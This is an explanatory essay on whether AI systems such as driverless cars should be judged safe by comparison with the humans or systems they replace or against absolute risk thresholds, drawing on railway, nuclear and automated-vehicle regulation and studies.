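# Judging the safety of AI systems against what they replace

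## What it means to judge a system against the one it replaces

An AI system usually takes over a job that a person or an older system already does, such as driving a taxi or answering customers' questions. Someone, perhaps a regulator, a hospital manager or an engineer at the company that built it, must first decide whether the new system is safe enough. They can compare it with whatever it would replace, or they can set a fixed limit on risk and ignore what is there now. The two methods often give the same answer, but when they don't, the choice of method determines whether the system is judged safe enough.

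The *incumbent* is the human, process or system now doing the job. The *candidate* is the new system or version proposed to replace it. The *comparator* is whatever the decision-maker measures the candidate against. It may be the incumbent as it is, or an idealised version, such as a careful and competent driver instead of the drivers actually on the road. The *baseline* is the comparator's measured level of safety, which means little unless it specifies a place, a period and a kind of harm, as in deaths per billion kilometres on German motorways over the past five years.

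An *incumbent-relative standard* allows a candidate if it is at least about as safe as the incumbent. An *absolute threshold* is a limit on risk that applies however risky the incumbent is.

### When the two standards disagree

Suppose the absolute threshold is 1 harm per million uses. If the incumbent causes 8 harms per million uses and the candidate would cause 4, the candidate passes the comparison because it halves the harm, but its rate is still four times the threshold. In a different job, the incumbent might cause 0.2 harms per million uses and the candidate 0.6. That candidate is within the threshold but would cause three times as many harms as the system it would replace.

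At ten million uses a year, a regulator who applies the limit to the first job keeps an incumbent that harms 80 people a year instead of a replacement that would harm 40. Applying the limit to the second job lets the number of people harmed each year rise from 2 to 6 without anyone breaking a rule.

If *i* is the incumbent's rate of harm, *c* the candidate's and *L* the limit, the candidate passes a plain comparison when *c* ≤ *i* and passes the threshold when *c* ≤ *L*. The two standards therefore disagree exactly when *c* falls between *i* and *L*. Combining them does not resolve the disagreement, because a regulator who requires both tests rejects both candidates above, and one who accepts either test approves both.

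"At least about as safe" is also vaguer than it looks, because it can stand for three different demands:

- *Better than*: the candidate's rate of harm must be lower than the incumbent's, *c* < *i*.
- *Equivalent to*: the candidate's rate must lie within a set distance of the incumbent's, on either side.
- *Not worse by more than a margin*: the candidate's rate may exceed the incumbent's by up to a fixed amount *m*, so that *c* ≤ *i* + *m*, and it may be as much safer as its makers can manage. Medical researchers use this form in what they call non-inferiority trials.

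If the incumbent is at 0.2 and the margin is 0.1, a candidate at 0.25 fails the first demand but meets the third. When people argue about whether a system is "as safe as a human", they sometimes disagree about which of these demands the phrase refers to.

### How the railways handle it

Safety engineers were already using both kinds of standard when *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) surveyed European railways. France used a comparison, Germany a fixed cap, and Britain a mixture of limits and cost judgements.

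The French rule is called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". It requires a new guided transport system (a train, metro or tram line) to offer a level of risk at least as good overall as that of any equivalent existing system. Because only the overall risk is compared, the supplier may accept a little more risk from one hazard in return for less from another, as long as the total is no higher. Knochenhauer and colleagues also read "at least" as an implicit demand for progress. That seems to go beyond the wording, which a system exactly as safe as the old one would satisfy.

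German engineers mainly used minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which instead starts from the rate at which people die of natural causes, such as illness, at the age when that rate is lowest. In developed countries, that age is between about 5 and 15, and the rate is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. The principle assumes that each person lives with 20 technical systems at once and allows each system to contribute at most 5% of that natural rate. Each system may therefore cause at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year, or roughly one per billion person-hours.

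MEM counts as an absolute threshold because its cap stays the same however safe or dangerous the existing railway is. The cap still depends on a judgement about how many such systems people live with. It assumes twenty, which would together double a ten-year-old's risk of death if all of them ran at their cap. If people live with forty, the same reasoning would halve the cap for each.

Every fixed limit has the problem that someone must choose where to set it. Engineers often plot risks on a risk matrix, a coloured grid that marks some combinations of probability and severity as acceptable and others as unacceptable. Van Veen (2014) observed in *Is it safe enough?* that whoever draws the grid also picks the values along its edges.

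The British approach, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), divides risk into three regions. Above an upper limit, the risk is intolerable, and the operation should not go ahead unless the operator can reduce it. Below a lower limit, the risk is small enough that strenuous efforts to reduce it further are unnecessary. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For individual risk, Knochenhauer and colleagues give the upper limits of Britain's Health and Safety Executive as 1 death per 1,000 people a year for workers and 1 per 10,000 for the public. The lower limit is 1 per million.

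ALARP has absolute thresholds at its edges, but in its middle region the engineer compares the system with a safer version of itself that someone could reasonably build. The incumbent can still be relevant here, as evidence of what is practicable. In the second example above, a developer whose candidate causes 0.6 harms per million uses would have some trouble arguing that 0.2 is impracticable when the existing system already achieves it.

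### Comparison as one route among several

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets out a common safety method for significant changes to a railway, does not favour any one of these national approaches. It allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The company proposing the change can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly and check it against a criterion. The company can also combine these methods, and the independent body that assesses the work cannot dictate which ones it uses.

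The comparison route is the closest thing in European law to a detailed standard for judging machines against what they replace. The company names a *reference system*, which must have similar functions and interfaces to the new one and run under similar operational and environmental conditions. The reference system must also have proved acceptably safe in use, so that it "would therefore still qualify for approval" today. Where the new system differs from the reference, the company must show "at least the same safety level". If it can't, it must use one of the other two routes to identify extra safety measures.

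The fixed numbers apply to the explicit route. Under a 2015 amendment, if the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the function fails no more than once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours. A fleet of 10,000 units running day and night would need more than eleven years to accumulate a billion hours, so engineers have to argue largely from the design that a function meets that limit.

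These targets are stated as absolute thresholds, but they also depend on how safe the existing system is. A member state can ask for a stricter target where it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A company can use a looser one for a specific hazard if it shows that the country's existing level of safety will still be maintained. The absolute limit set for European train control also came from a one-time comparison with existing railways. According to Knochenhauer and colleagues, the group responsible for its safety targets asked experts from the German and French railways to work out tolerable hazard rates. The general approach was GAMAB, using the accident statistics and operating experience of existing railways.

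Nuclear regulation is similarly mixed. Berg's *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* (2008) reports that some countries set numerical criteria, while others set none and expect a new plant's risk to be comparable to or lower than that of existing plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance sets the objective for severe damage to a reactor core at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for future ones. A new plant that only matched an existing plant exactly at its objective would therefore have ten times the risk set as the objective for new plants.

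### Four choices every comparative rule must make

Anyone who writes a comparative rule must decide what to compare the new system with, what evidence to accept, how much worse the new system may be, and what to do when the baseline changes. The French rules are a useful example because the authorities have had to spell out their answers. The current legal form of GAMAB is GAME, "overall at least equivalent". STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, explains how to apply it in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

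STRMTG normally requires a new metro to be compared with an existing metro, and a new tram with an existing tram, even if passengers would otherwise have travelled another way. A developer cannot claim credit for people who will switch from cars to the new line, even if the switch would save lives, because STRMTG expects such credits to make future systems less safe.

The same agency applies this reasoning to driverless vehicles in its guide for automated road transport, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025). A developer who argues safety by comparison must normally choose another automated system as the reference, and again gets no credit for drawing people away from conventional road traffic. If no comparable system exists, the developer carries out a dedicated safety study instead. By contrast, a German government ethics commission had earlier asked for a "positive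 risk balance", meaning that automated driving should cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then head of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, wrote that GAMAB could support an argument that an automated car need only match the average human driver. But he wrote that one could just as well argue that automated driving is a fundamentally new technology and does not replace the driver at all, which would leave no existing system to compare it with.

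The next choice is what evidence to use. STRMTG wants a reference system to have operated for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. The new system has no such record, so the developer lists every difference between it and the reference and evaluates each one. This works well enough for a tram with a new type of door. It is hard to see how it would work for software that replaces a person, because nobody can list every difference between a neural network and a taxi driver. This pushes the decision-maker towards counting outcomes, and the conditions in which they are counted then matter a great deal. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that the UN and EU rules it examined both take human driving performance as the baseline, but that only the EU rule ties its criteria to the conditions in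 which the particular system will operate.

The margin in GAMAB is nominally zero. The word "overall" allows a candidate to be worse on particular hazards, but STRMTG limits these trade-offs. A developer may not offset a higher risk of derailment, collision or fire, which can hurt many people at once, with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians. A margin of exactly zero is also difficult to enforce statistically. Any finite amount of data leaves some chance that the candidate is slightly worse, so someone has to decide how large a shortfall and how much doubt to accept.

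Then there is time. The incumbent may get safer or more dangerous, the conditions around it may change, and today's candidate will be tomorrow's incumbent. Rail regulators have three partial answers to this:

- The French decree defines equivalence in light of current good practice, so a developer who copies a twenty-year-old tram must still account for every standard that has changed since.
- Under the EU method, a company deciding whether a change is significant enough to need the full risk process must also count recent safety-related changes that it had judged not significant. A series of small steps is therefore harder to wave through one at a time.
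- Both the French and the EU rules disqualify a bad reference. STRMTG puts it bluntly: proving a new system equivalent to an unsatisfactory one cannot get it into service.

That last condition makes the comparative test depend on an absolute one, since someone has to judge the existing system acceptable in its own right before comparing anything with it. No one has ever approved human drivers as a system in this way, and it isn't obvious that they would pass.

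## The argument for allowing a safer replacement

If human drivers might fail an absolute threshold, a regulator who applies one only to machines could end up protecting the more dangerous of the two. The argument for judging a candidate against the incumbent starts from that worry:

1. If the regulator refuses the candidate, the incumbent stays in use.
2. The candidate would cause less expected harm than the incumbent.
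3. A regulator should prefer the option with less expected harm.
4. So the regulator should allow a candidate that is safer than the incumbent, even if it misses an absolute threshold.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premises don't include the threshold, so the candidate's failure to meet it doesn't affect the conclusion. Anyone who would still refuse the candidate must reject at least one premise, and there are reasonable grounds to doubt each one.

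### Does the incumbent really stay?

Peter Huber, an engineer then clerking at the US Supreme Court, thought American law routinely kept out new products and so protected older, worse ones. He argued this in two 1983 pieces, the law review article "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation" and the magazine article *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*. He observed that Congress usually controls old risks by setting standards and new ones by screening. An agency that sets standards must show that a product is unacceptably hazardous before it can act. An agency that screens can keep a product off the market until the maker proves it acceptably safe. The gap between those two tests is wide, and an old product that falls within it stays on sale while a new one with the same risk cannot enter the market.

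Screening also makes the maker of a new product pay for the evidence of its safety. If a pesticide needs $20 million of tests and would earn its maker $19 million, the maker won't submit it, however safe it is.

Huber's clearest example is artificial sweeteners. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame after a ten-year delay, and only because it found that aspartame met an objective level of safety. The law did not allow the FDA to approve aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin, which Congress had kept legal by a special act despite some evidence of risk. The FDA also banned bottles made of acrylonitrile, a carcinogenic plastic, because small amounts leached into the drink. Before plastic bottles, exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, but the agency had no legal power to compare the risks of plastic and glass.

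Huber's explanation was mostly political. Manufacturers and customers notice when an agency restricts a product they already make or use, but the people who would have benefited from a new product usually never find out that the agency kept it off the market. He proposed putting products that substitute for one another under a single agency, which would compare their risks.

His examples show that strict screening can protect a worse incumbent, though he did not count how often it does. They support at least allowing a regulator to consider what a product would replace. They do not establish his broader claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", which, if true, would leave a regulator with little need to compare anything.

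But refusing a replacement need not leave the incumbent unchanged, because someone could withdraw, restrict or repair it. This objection comes up often in arguments about driverless cars. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues for public transport, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Waymo, which runs the driverless taxis, replies in its public FAQ that society can support driverless cars without taking away from other safety measures.

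The objection seems stronger against spending public money on driverless cars than against licensing them, because refusing a licence does not lead to a new bus line. A regulator who turns down a replacement because a better option exists needs some reason to think that someone will take that option. Congress had already ruled out withdrawing saccharin, so refusing aspartame would have left people with saccharin.

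An AI system could be hard to repair through recalls if its mistakes have no single traceable cause. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a vehicle recall normally starts from a specific defect, such as an airbag that fails to open. Regulators tend not to recall a car for crashing more often than others if no one can identify why.

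The decision is hard when a deployed AI system turns out to be unsafe and its successor is safer but still over the limit. Suppose a system that gives medical advice causes 8 harms per million uses, its successor would cause 4, and the limit is 1. Withdrawing the system and blocking its successor leaves people with whatever they would use otherwise. This is the safest choice if they would call a nurse's phone line that causes 2 harms per million calls. But if they would go without advice, and that would cause 10 harms per million questions, it is the worst choice and allowing the successor is the best.

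A company can usually switch off its own software, whereas no regulator can take all of a country's drivers off the road. If the unsafe version is still running, that is partly the company's decision, so the company can't reasonably expect the regulator to accept it as a given. A purely comparative rule would even reward the company for having deployed a bad system, since a worse system is easier to improve on. The French and EU railway rules avoid this by not allowing an unsatisfactory system to be used as a reference.

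Refusing to allow the successor can still do harm while the old version remains in use. The regulator could instead order the company to install the successor immediately as a repair, and set a date by which the successor must either meet the limit or be withdrawn. This would reduce the harm immediately without accepting 4 per million as a safe level.

### When a safer system causes more harm

A candidate that causes less harm per use than the incumbent can still increase total harm if use grows enough. Let *i* and *c* be the harm per use from the incumbent and the candidate, *N* the number of uses now and *M* the number after the replacement. Total harm rises when *cM* > *iN*, that is, when *M*/*N* > *i*/*c*. If the candidate causes 80% less harm per use, *c* is one-fifth of *i*, and total harm rises only if use grows to more than five times its current level.

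| Reduction in harm per use | Use at which total harm is unchanged | Increase in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 11% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |
| 80% | 5 times | 400% |
| 95% | 20 times | 1,900% |

Waymo gives a very different figure in its FAQ. It cites reductions of more than 80% in several kinds of crash, and concludes that total vehicle miles would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. It doesn't show its calculation, but someone probably assumed that an 80% rise in driving would cancel out an 80% fall in the crash rate. If driverless cars with an 80% lower crash rate replaced all human driving, and total miles then rose by 80%, there would be 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 times as many crashes as before. That is a fall of 64%, so on this reading Waymo has understated its case.

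The calculation changes while people still do most of the driving. It then depends on how many miles driverless cars drive for each human mile they displace, and the break-even is five. Suppose people drive 100 miles, and driverless cars displace 20 of those miles but drive 100 themselves. The number of crashes stays the same and total miles rise by 80%, which matches Waymo's figure. If the cars displace only 1 human mile and drive 5, the number of crashes again stays the same, but total miles rise by just 4%. With a small fleet, a small increase in traffic could therefore cancel the benefit.

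It is uncertain how much extra driving to expect from driverless cars. For *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb and colleagues (2022) imitated owning one by giving 43 households around Sacramento a chauffeur for one or two weeks. Average mileage rose by 60%, and over half of the increase came from trips on which the chauffeur was alone in the car. Mileage rose by 83% in an earlier trial with 13 volunteers, described in *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars* (Brasuell, 2019). These figures could be too high, because people who have a chauffeur for a fortnight may well find more errands for the car than they would in an ordinary year.

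Even so, the size of the safety advantage matters. If driving rose by 60%, cars that were 80% safer per mile would still reduce total harm by 68%, but cars that were only 10% safer would increase it by 44%.

The evidence on how driverless taxis affect total driving is also mixed. Streetsblog cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft vehicles with human drivers. Waymo cites studies suggesting that shared driverless cars could greatly reduce total driving. Koopman would account for any extra driving by counting harm per person instead of per mile. One reader replied that extra trips also benefit the people who take them. The reader wrote that a 40 mph limit on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but society wouldn't accept it.

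Use could grow far more with software, because each use may cost almost nothing. People might easily ask a free medical chatbot more than five times as many questions as they would have asked a doctor. But many of those questions would otherwise have gone unanswered, and for those the chatbot would be replacing no advice rather than a doctor's.

A candidate can also satisfy the second premise when its actual rate of harm is very uncertain, because the premise concerns only the expected rate. Suppose the incumbent causes 8 harms per million uses, and the candidate is equally likely to cause 2 or 10. The candidate's expected rate is 6, so it satisfies the premise despite an even chance of being worse. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) expect companies to launch driverless cars before they have enough crash data to be confident of the outcome.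 Koopman and Wagner would accept less certainty at launch if the company had good engineering, a strong safety culture and stricter monitoring afterwards. In the example, that makes sense if someone would quickly notice a rate of 10 and could withdraw the system.

### What it costs to wait

Preferring less expected harm is more controversial when the regulator adds up harm over decades, because a strict standard can then lead to more deaths by delaying a system that would have improved. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, estimated the additional deaths from such a delay for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017).

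*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study, compares three policies. One allows consumers to use driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others make consumers wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. All three standards are comparative, so the study does not directly test an absolute threshold. It does estimate how many more people would die on the roads if driverless cars had to be much safer than human drivers, rather than slightly safer, before consumers could use them.

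In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that their model does not predict how the technology will develop. The user supplies assumptions about several things:

- how fast travel would grow without driverless cars, and how much safer ordinary cars become
- when driverless cars arrive, how widely they spread and how much extra travel they cause
- how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve and whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements.

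The model then calculates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions. In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored, in many cases by more than half a million.

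RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than humans go on sale in 2020, account for 80% of US miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

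These results depend heavily on the assumption that cars learn by driving. In the early-launch scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than humans by 2035, five years before the strict policy lets anyone buy one. Kalra and Groves found that deaths could be similar under the two policies if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but considered that implausible.

Waymo's record suggests that a self-driving car can become much safer than human drivers well before most people own one. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, less than a hundredth of one percent of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Their rate of crashes causing injury was already 82% below the human benchmark. Waymo still had to run taxis on public roads to reach that rate, and the comparison covers only surface streets in a few cities with little snow. But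 if cars can improve this much before they are common, waiting for a 75% improvement might lead to far fewer deaths than RAND's worst cases suggest.

The same reasoning could also justify launching a car that is slightly worse than a human driver, provided it would improve quickly enough. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares early driverless cars with new human drivers, noting that society lets learners onto the road at a fairly low standard because they need to drive to become good. Koopman considers a whole fleet that drives like the average 18-year-old. Today young drivers are a small share of traffic, they mature within a few years, and other drivers often compensate for their mistakes. If most cars in a city drove that way, the roads could be more dangerous until the software improved.

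Early failures could also delay adoption. Groves told Consumer Watchdog that if the public was not ready for deaths involving driverless cars, the technology might go "on ice for 20 years". RAND's two scenarios are also 20 years apart, so a backlash that long could cancel the whole advantage of launching early.

By a rough calculation, launching early would save more lives on average than waiting unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47% (1 − 580,000/1,100,000). This assumes the worst case, in which the backlash ends driverless cars until after 2070, before they have saved anyone. It also assumes that waiting carries no risk of a backlash, although nearly perfect cars would eventually kill someone too. So far the backlash has been milder. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise service dragged a woman 20 feet in 2023. Cruise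 no longer exists, but Waymo has kept expanding.

Because of this risk, Kalra and Groves recommended a middle ground, in which cars would have to be more than just better than average but would not need to be close to perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro and stated that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

Some advocates now apply the argument to past decisions. In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer blame Congress for failing to pass two driverless-car bills in 2017. They count more than 278,000 US traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024 and write of an "invisible graveyard" of people killed by excessive caution. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths, but don't estimate how many they would have prevented. It was also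 unclear in 2017 whether driverless cars were safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Groves pointed out that year that there was no accepted way to tell. Frazier and Thierer extend the lesson to AI regulation in general, where the second premise would need its own evidence for each system.

Better numbers would not settle the moral question. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against research into the ethics of driverless cars is that it might delay their introduction, and the delay would cause deaths. It replies that this argument assumes saving the most lives is all that matters, and that people might reject a fall in total deaths if, for example, more cyclists died.

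### Being stricter with machines than with people

People who favour early deployment often complain that the public forgives human drivers for mistakes it would never accept from a machine. They ask why the machine should have to meet a higher standard if both mistakes kill someone.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, presents two medical analogies in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025). A neurosurgeon points out that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo, and calls for the same urgency in adopting driverless cars. A writer who has published a book on driverless cars replies that a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless-car testing would surely have been stopped, and that a drug company cannot excuse those deaths by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway.

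The second analogy misdescribes how trials work. Several of Schneier's readers objected that patients do die in cancer trials, and that what matters is whether more die with the treatment than without it. But the two cases do differ, because patients agree to join a trial and pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with an experimental car.

A better reason for strictness is that a fault in a driverless car's software can be in every car that runs it, while one bad human driver endangers only the people nearby. Another is that the software's maker can correct the fault in a way that nobody can correct human inattention, so leaving it there is harder to excuse.

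People also do not judge one another purely by averages. A driver who keeps running red lights can lose their licence before hurting anyone, even if their city has fewer crashes than most. Koopman proposes, among other requirements, that a driverless car should do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence. He thinks the complaint that the public expects perfection deflects reasonable concerns, but he sees no reason to keep an imperfect car off the road once it meets all his requirements.

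The argument against a stricter standard is that the existing system will hurt people while a safer replacement is held back. These people are harder to identify than the victims of a new machine, as Huber noticed with products that never reached the market, but their injuries are just as serious. Someone who demands extra safety only because a machine's mistakes feel worse is asking other people to risk injury because of that feeling.

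Some of the apparent double standard may be a disagreement about what to compare the system with. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most people rated their own driving as above average, and argues that this is why "safer than the average driver" fails to persuade them. Most drivers can in fact be safer than average, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate well above the typical driver's. For someone with half the average crash rate, switching to a car that is only 10% safer than average would raise their risk by 80%. That person has good reason to keep driving and equally good reason to want drunk drivers to switch.

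## Which human or system to compare with

"Safer than a human" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the human. Regulators, researchers and companies have used or suggested at least six comparators for driverless cars:

- *The average driver* stands for everyone on the road, weighted by how far they drive, and so includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.
- *The careful and competent driver* has the skill to drive safely and consistently uses it.
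- *Waymo's model driver* is a simulated person who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, meaning whatever they are about to hit.
- *The driver of a new vehicle* is an ordinary person whose car has the automatic braking and crash protection that many older cars lack.
- *The professional driver* drives a bus, taxi or lorry for a living, usually with extra training or a special licence.
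- *The best alternative available* is the safest other way to make the same journey, such as a bus, or a human-driven car that won't start if the driver has been drinking.

The right choice depends partly on what the decision-maker wants to know. To estimate how many lives a driverless fleet would save, a regulator needs to compare it with whoever would otherwise have driven those miles. For a taxi service, that may be a taxi driver rather than the average motorist. To decide how well a company's cars ought to drive, the regulator may prefer to compare them with an idealised driver. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a car matching the average crash rate would be, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober", which few people would defend as a design standard.

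The idealised drivers also differ from one another. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to judge driverless vehicles, suggests that an ideal driver who is never distracted or tired may, "under some definitions", resemble a careful and competent one. But Waymo uses its model to estimate how an attentive person would respond once a conflict has begun, whereas a careful driver also avoids some conflicts, for example by slowing down near a school before any child appears.

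Comparing driverless cars with new human-driven cars helps to separate the effect of the software from that of the car. Waymo's taxis are much newer than the average car on the road, so comparing them with all traffic could make the benefits of better brakes look like benefits of the software. A Waymo study cited by the Department for Transport therefore compares the company's cars with the latest generation of human-driven vehicles. This is a fairer test of the software, but if a driverless taxi replaces a fifteen-year-old hatchback, people on the street also benefit from the better brakes, which this comparison leaves out.

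If good alternatives exist, comparing a system with the best of them sets the highest standard. Goodall notes that speed limiters could eliminate speeding and compulsory alcohol detection would restrict drunk driving, though neither was mandatory in new American cars at the time. A driverless car might be safer than today's average driver but less safe than the same driver in a car with both devices. As with refusing a replacement, this comparison matters only if someone would actually fit the devices.

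### How far the target moves

Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, tried to estimate how often an idealised driver would crash. Ordinary crash records are a poor guide because police often miss distraction and tiredness, and nobody records either on journeys that end safely. Without knowing how much people drive while distracted, no one can work out how much more often distracted drivers crash.

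Goodall instead used a study that recorded about 30 million miles of driving with cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 Americans. Analysts checked 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of crash-free driving for signs of error or impairment. The samples show how common each behaviour is, and the crashes show how often it precedes a crash.

A "model driver" in Goodall's paper is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. People driving this way had 12.3% of the crashes, and Goodall calculated that they did about 18.7% of the driving. Their crash rate was therefore 0.123/0.187, or about two-thirds, of the average. Repeating the calculation for each quality separately gives the following rates:

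| Driving included | Crashes per 100 million miles | Reduction from the average |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 2,020 | none |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 2,007 | 0.6% |
| Free of any impairment | 1,954 | 3% |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% |
| Model driving | 1,347 | 33% |

Leaving out impaired driving lowers the target by only 3%, while leaving out distracted driving lowers it by a third. The main reason is that distraction is so common: drivers were distracted in about 52% of the samples. A regulator who requires a car to match an "unimpaired" driver is therefore asking for much less than one who requires it to match an "attentive" driver, although the two words sound similar. (The small gap between attentive and model driving means nothing, because Goodall's calculation relies on rounded figures.)

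These rates count crashes of every severity, including low-speed bumps that damage nothing, so they are much less useful for estimating deaths. Roughly three in ten American road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver, so excluding drunk drivers would probably lower a baseline for deaths by far more than 3%. Goodall applies the same one-third reduction to deaths as to crashes, which lowers the rate from 0.28 to 0.19 deaths of car occupants per 100 million person-miles, but the true figure for a model driver could be quite different.

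Some people in the data drove more safely than the model driver. Those driving with a child in the rear seat had 673 crashes per 100 million miles, half the model driver's rate. Some of that difference may come from when and where people drive children, but it suggests that humans can do better than just avoiding obvious mistakes.

Goodall considers buses the most applicable comparison among other forms of transport, because bus drivers have special licences and share the same roads. The result depends heavily on the measure:

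- Buses have 408 police-reportable crashes per 100 million vehicle-miles, against 214 for cars.
- Per hour, they have about a fifth fewer crashes than cars, because they travel much more slowly.
- Their occupants die at about one-nineteenth the rate of car occupants per mile travelled.
- They kill people outside the vehicle at twice the rate of cars per vehicle-mile.

Much of this reflects a bus's size, speed and urban routes rather than its driver's skill. Judging how well professionals drive would require figures for professionals in ordinary cars.

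A safety target can be set as a percentile of drivers, which avoids having to describe a particular driver. In the survey by Nees that Goodall discusses, the median participant wanted a driverless car to rank 8.7 percentile points above themselves. Such targets are hard to apply to crash records because most drivers go years without a crash. The 3,546 people in the American driving study had 1,148 crashes between them, so at least two-thirds had none. On those records, a car would have to never crash to be safer than, say, 90% of drivers.

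### Germany's positive balance of risks

Germany's ethics commission chose human driving in general as the standard for comparison. Its 2017 rules require a positive risk balance, meaning that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". A car somewhat safer than the average driver could meet this standard and still be less safe than a careful driver.

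The word "balance" also allows a car to cause some harms that a human would not, as long as it prevents more. The commission did not think the risks that remained for technical reasons should keep automated driving off the road if the overall balance was positive. It also set the long-term aim of eliminating harm entirely.

Anyone who compares an automated car with human drivers must decide which human driving to count. Suppose the car can travel at up to 130 km/h on a German motorway, where many stretches have no speed limit. If its maker counts only human crashes at speeds up to 130 km/h, the comparison leaves out crashes at 180 km/h that the car would prevent by never going that fast. If the maker counts all crashes, the car is compared partly with people who choose to drive at 180 km/h. The broader count is better for estimating the total effect on safety, while the narrower one is better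 for judging how well the car handles the roads it was designed for.

### Britain's two tests

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* compares automated vehicles with both an idealised driver and the actual state of the roads. Under the Act, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

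A vehicle could meet either aim and miss the other. Goodall's figures are 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles for the average driver and about 1,350 for the model driver. If the model driver counts as careful and competent, a car with 1,600 crashes per 100 million miles would miss the first aim. But it would meet the second, because replacing average drivers with it mile for mile would reduce crashes by 21%.

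Suppose that another car has 1,300 crashes per 100 million miles, which passes the first test. If such cars replaced all human driving and people travelled 60% further as a result, as in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment, there would be 2,080 crashes for every 2,020 today, even though every car drove like a careful person. Deaths could also rise if passengers came mainly from buses. Goodall estimates 0.19 deaths per 100 million person-miles for occupants of a car with a model driver, against 0.015 for bus occupants.

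No single car can pass or fail the second test, because it concerns the combined effect of all authorised vehicles. The two aims bind the minister who writes the principles and are not separate tests for each vehicle. The Department for Transport expects that meeting the first aim will achieve the second. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. That is likely if driverless cars mostly replace ordinary car journeys, but it depends on how much extra driving they cause, which a test of the car's behaviour cannot measure.

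### Why the draft uses a careful and competent driver

The Department for Transport opened its consultation on the draft principles on 17 June 2026. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had already considered three standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should generally be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed about the rest.

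The no-fault standard is stricter than it may sound, since even careful people occasionally cause accidents. But it could also be too lenient. Good drivers often avoid crashes that would have been someone else's fault, and a car could meet the standard without doing so.

When a previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The department asked again in 2025 and received 80 responses. Its summary of them, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports a common objection that comparison with human drivers, particularly average ones, could entrench an unambitious standard. Some respondents thought the public would expect driverless cars to be closer to trains and aircraft in safety.

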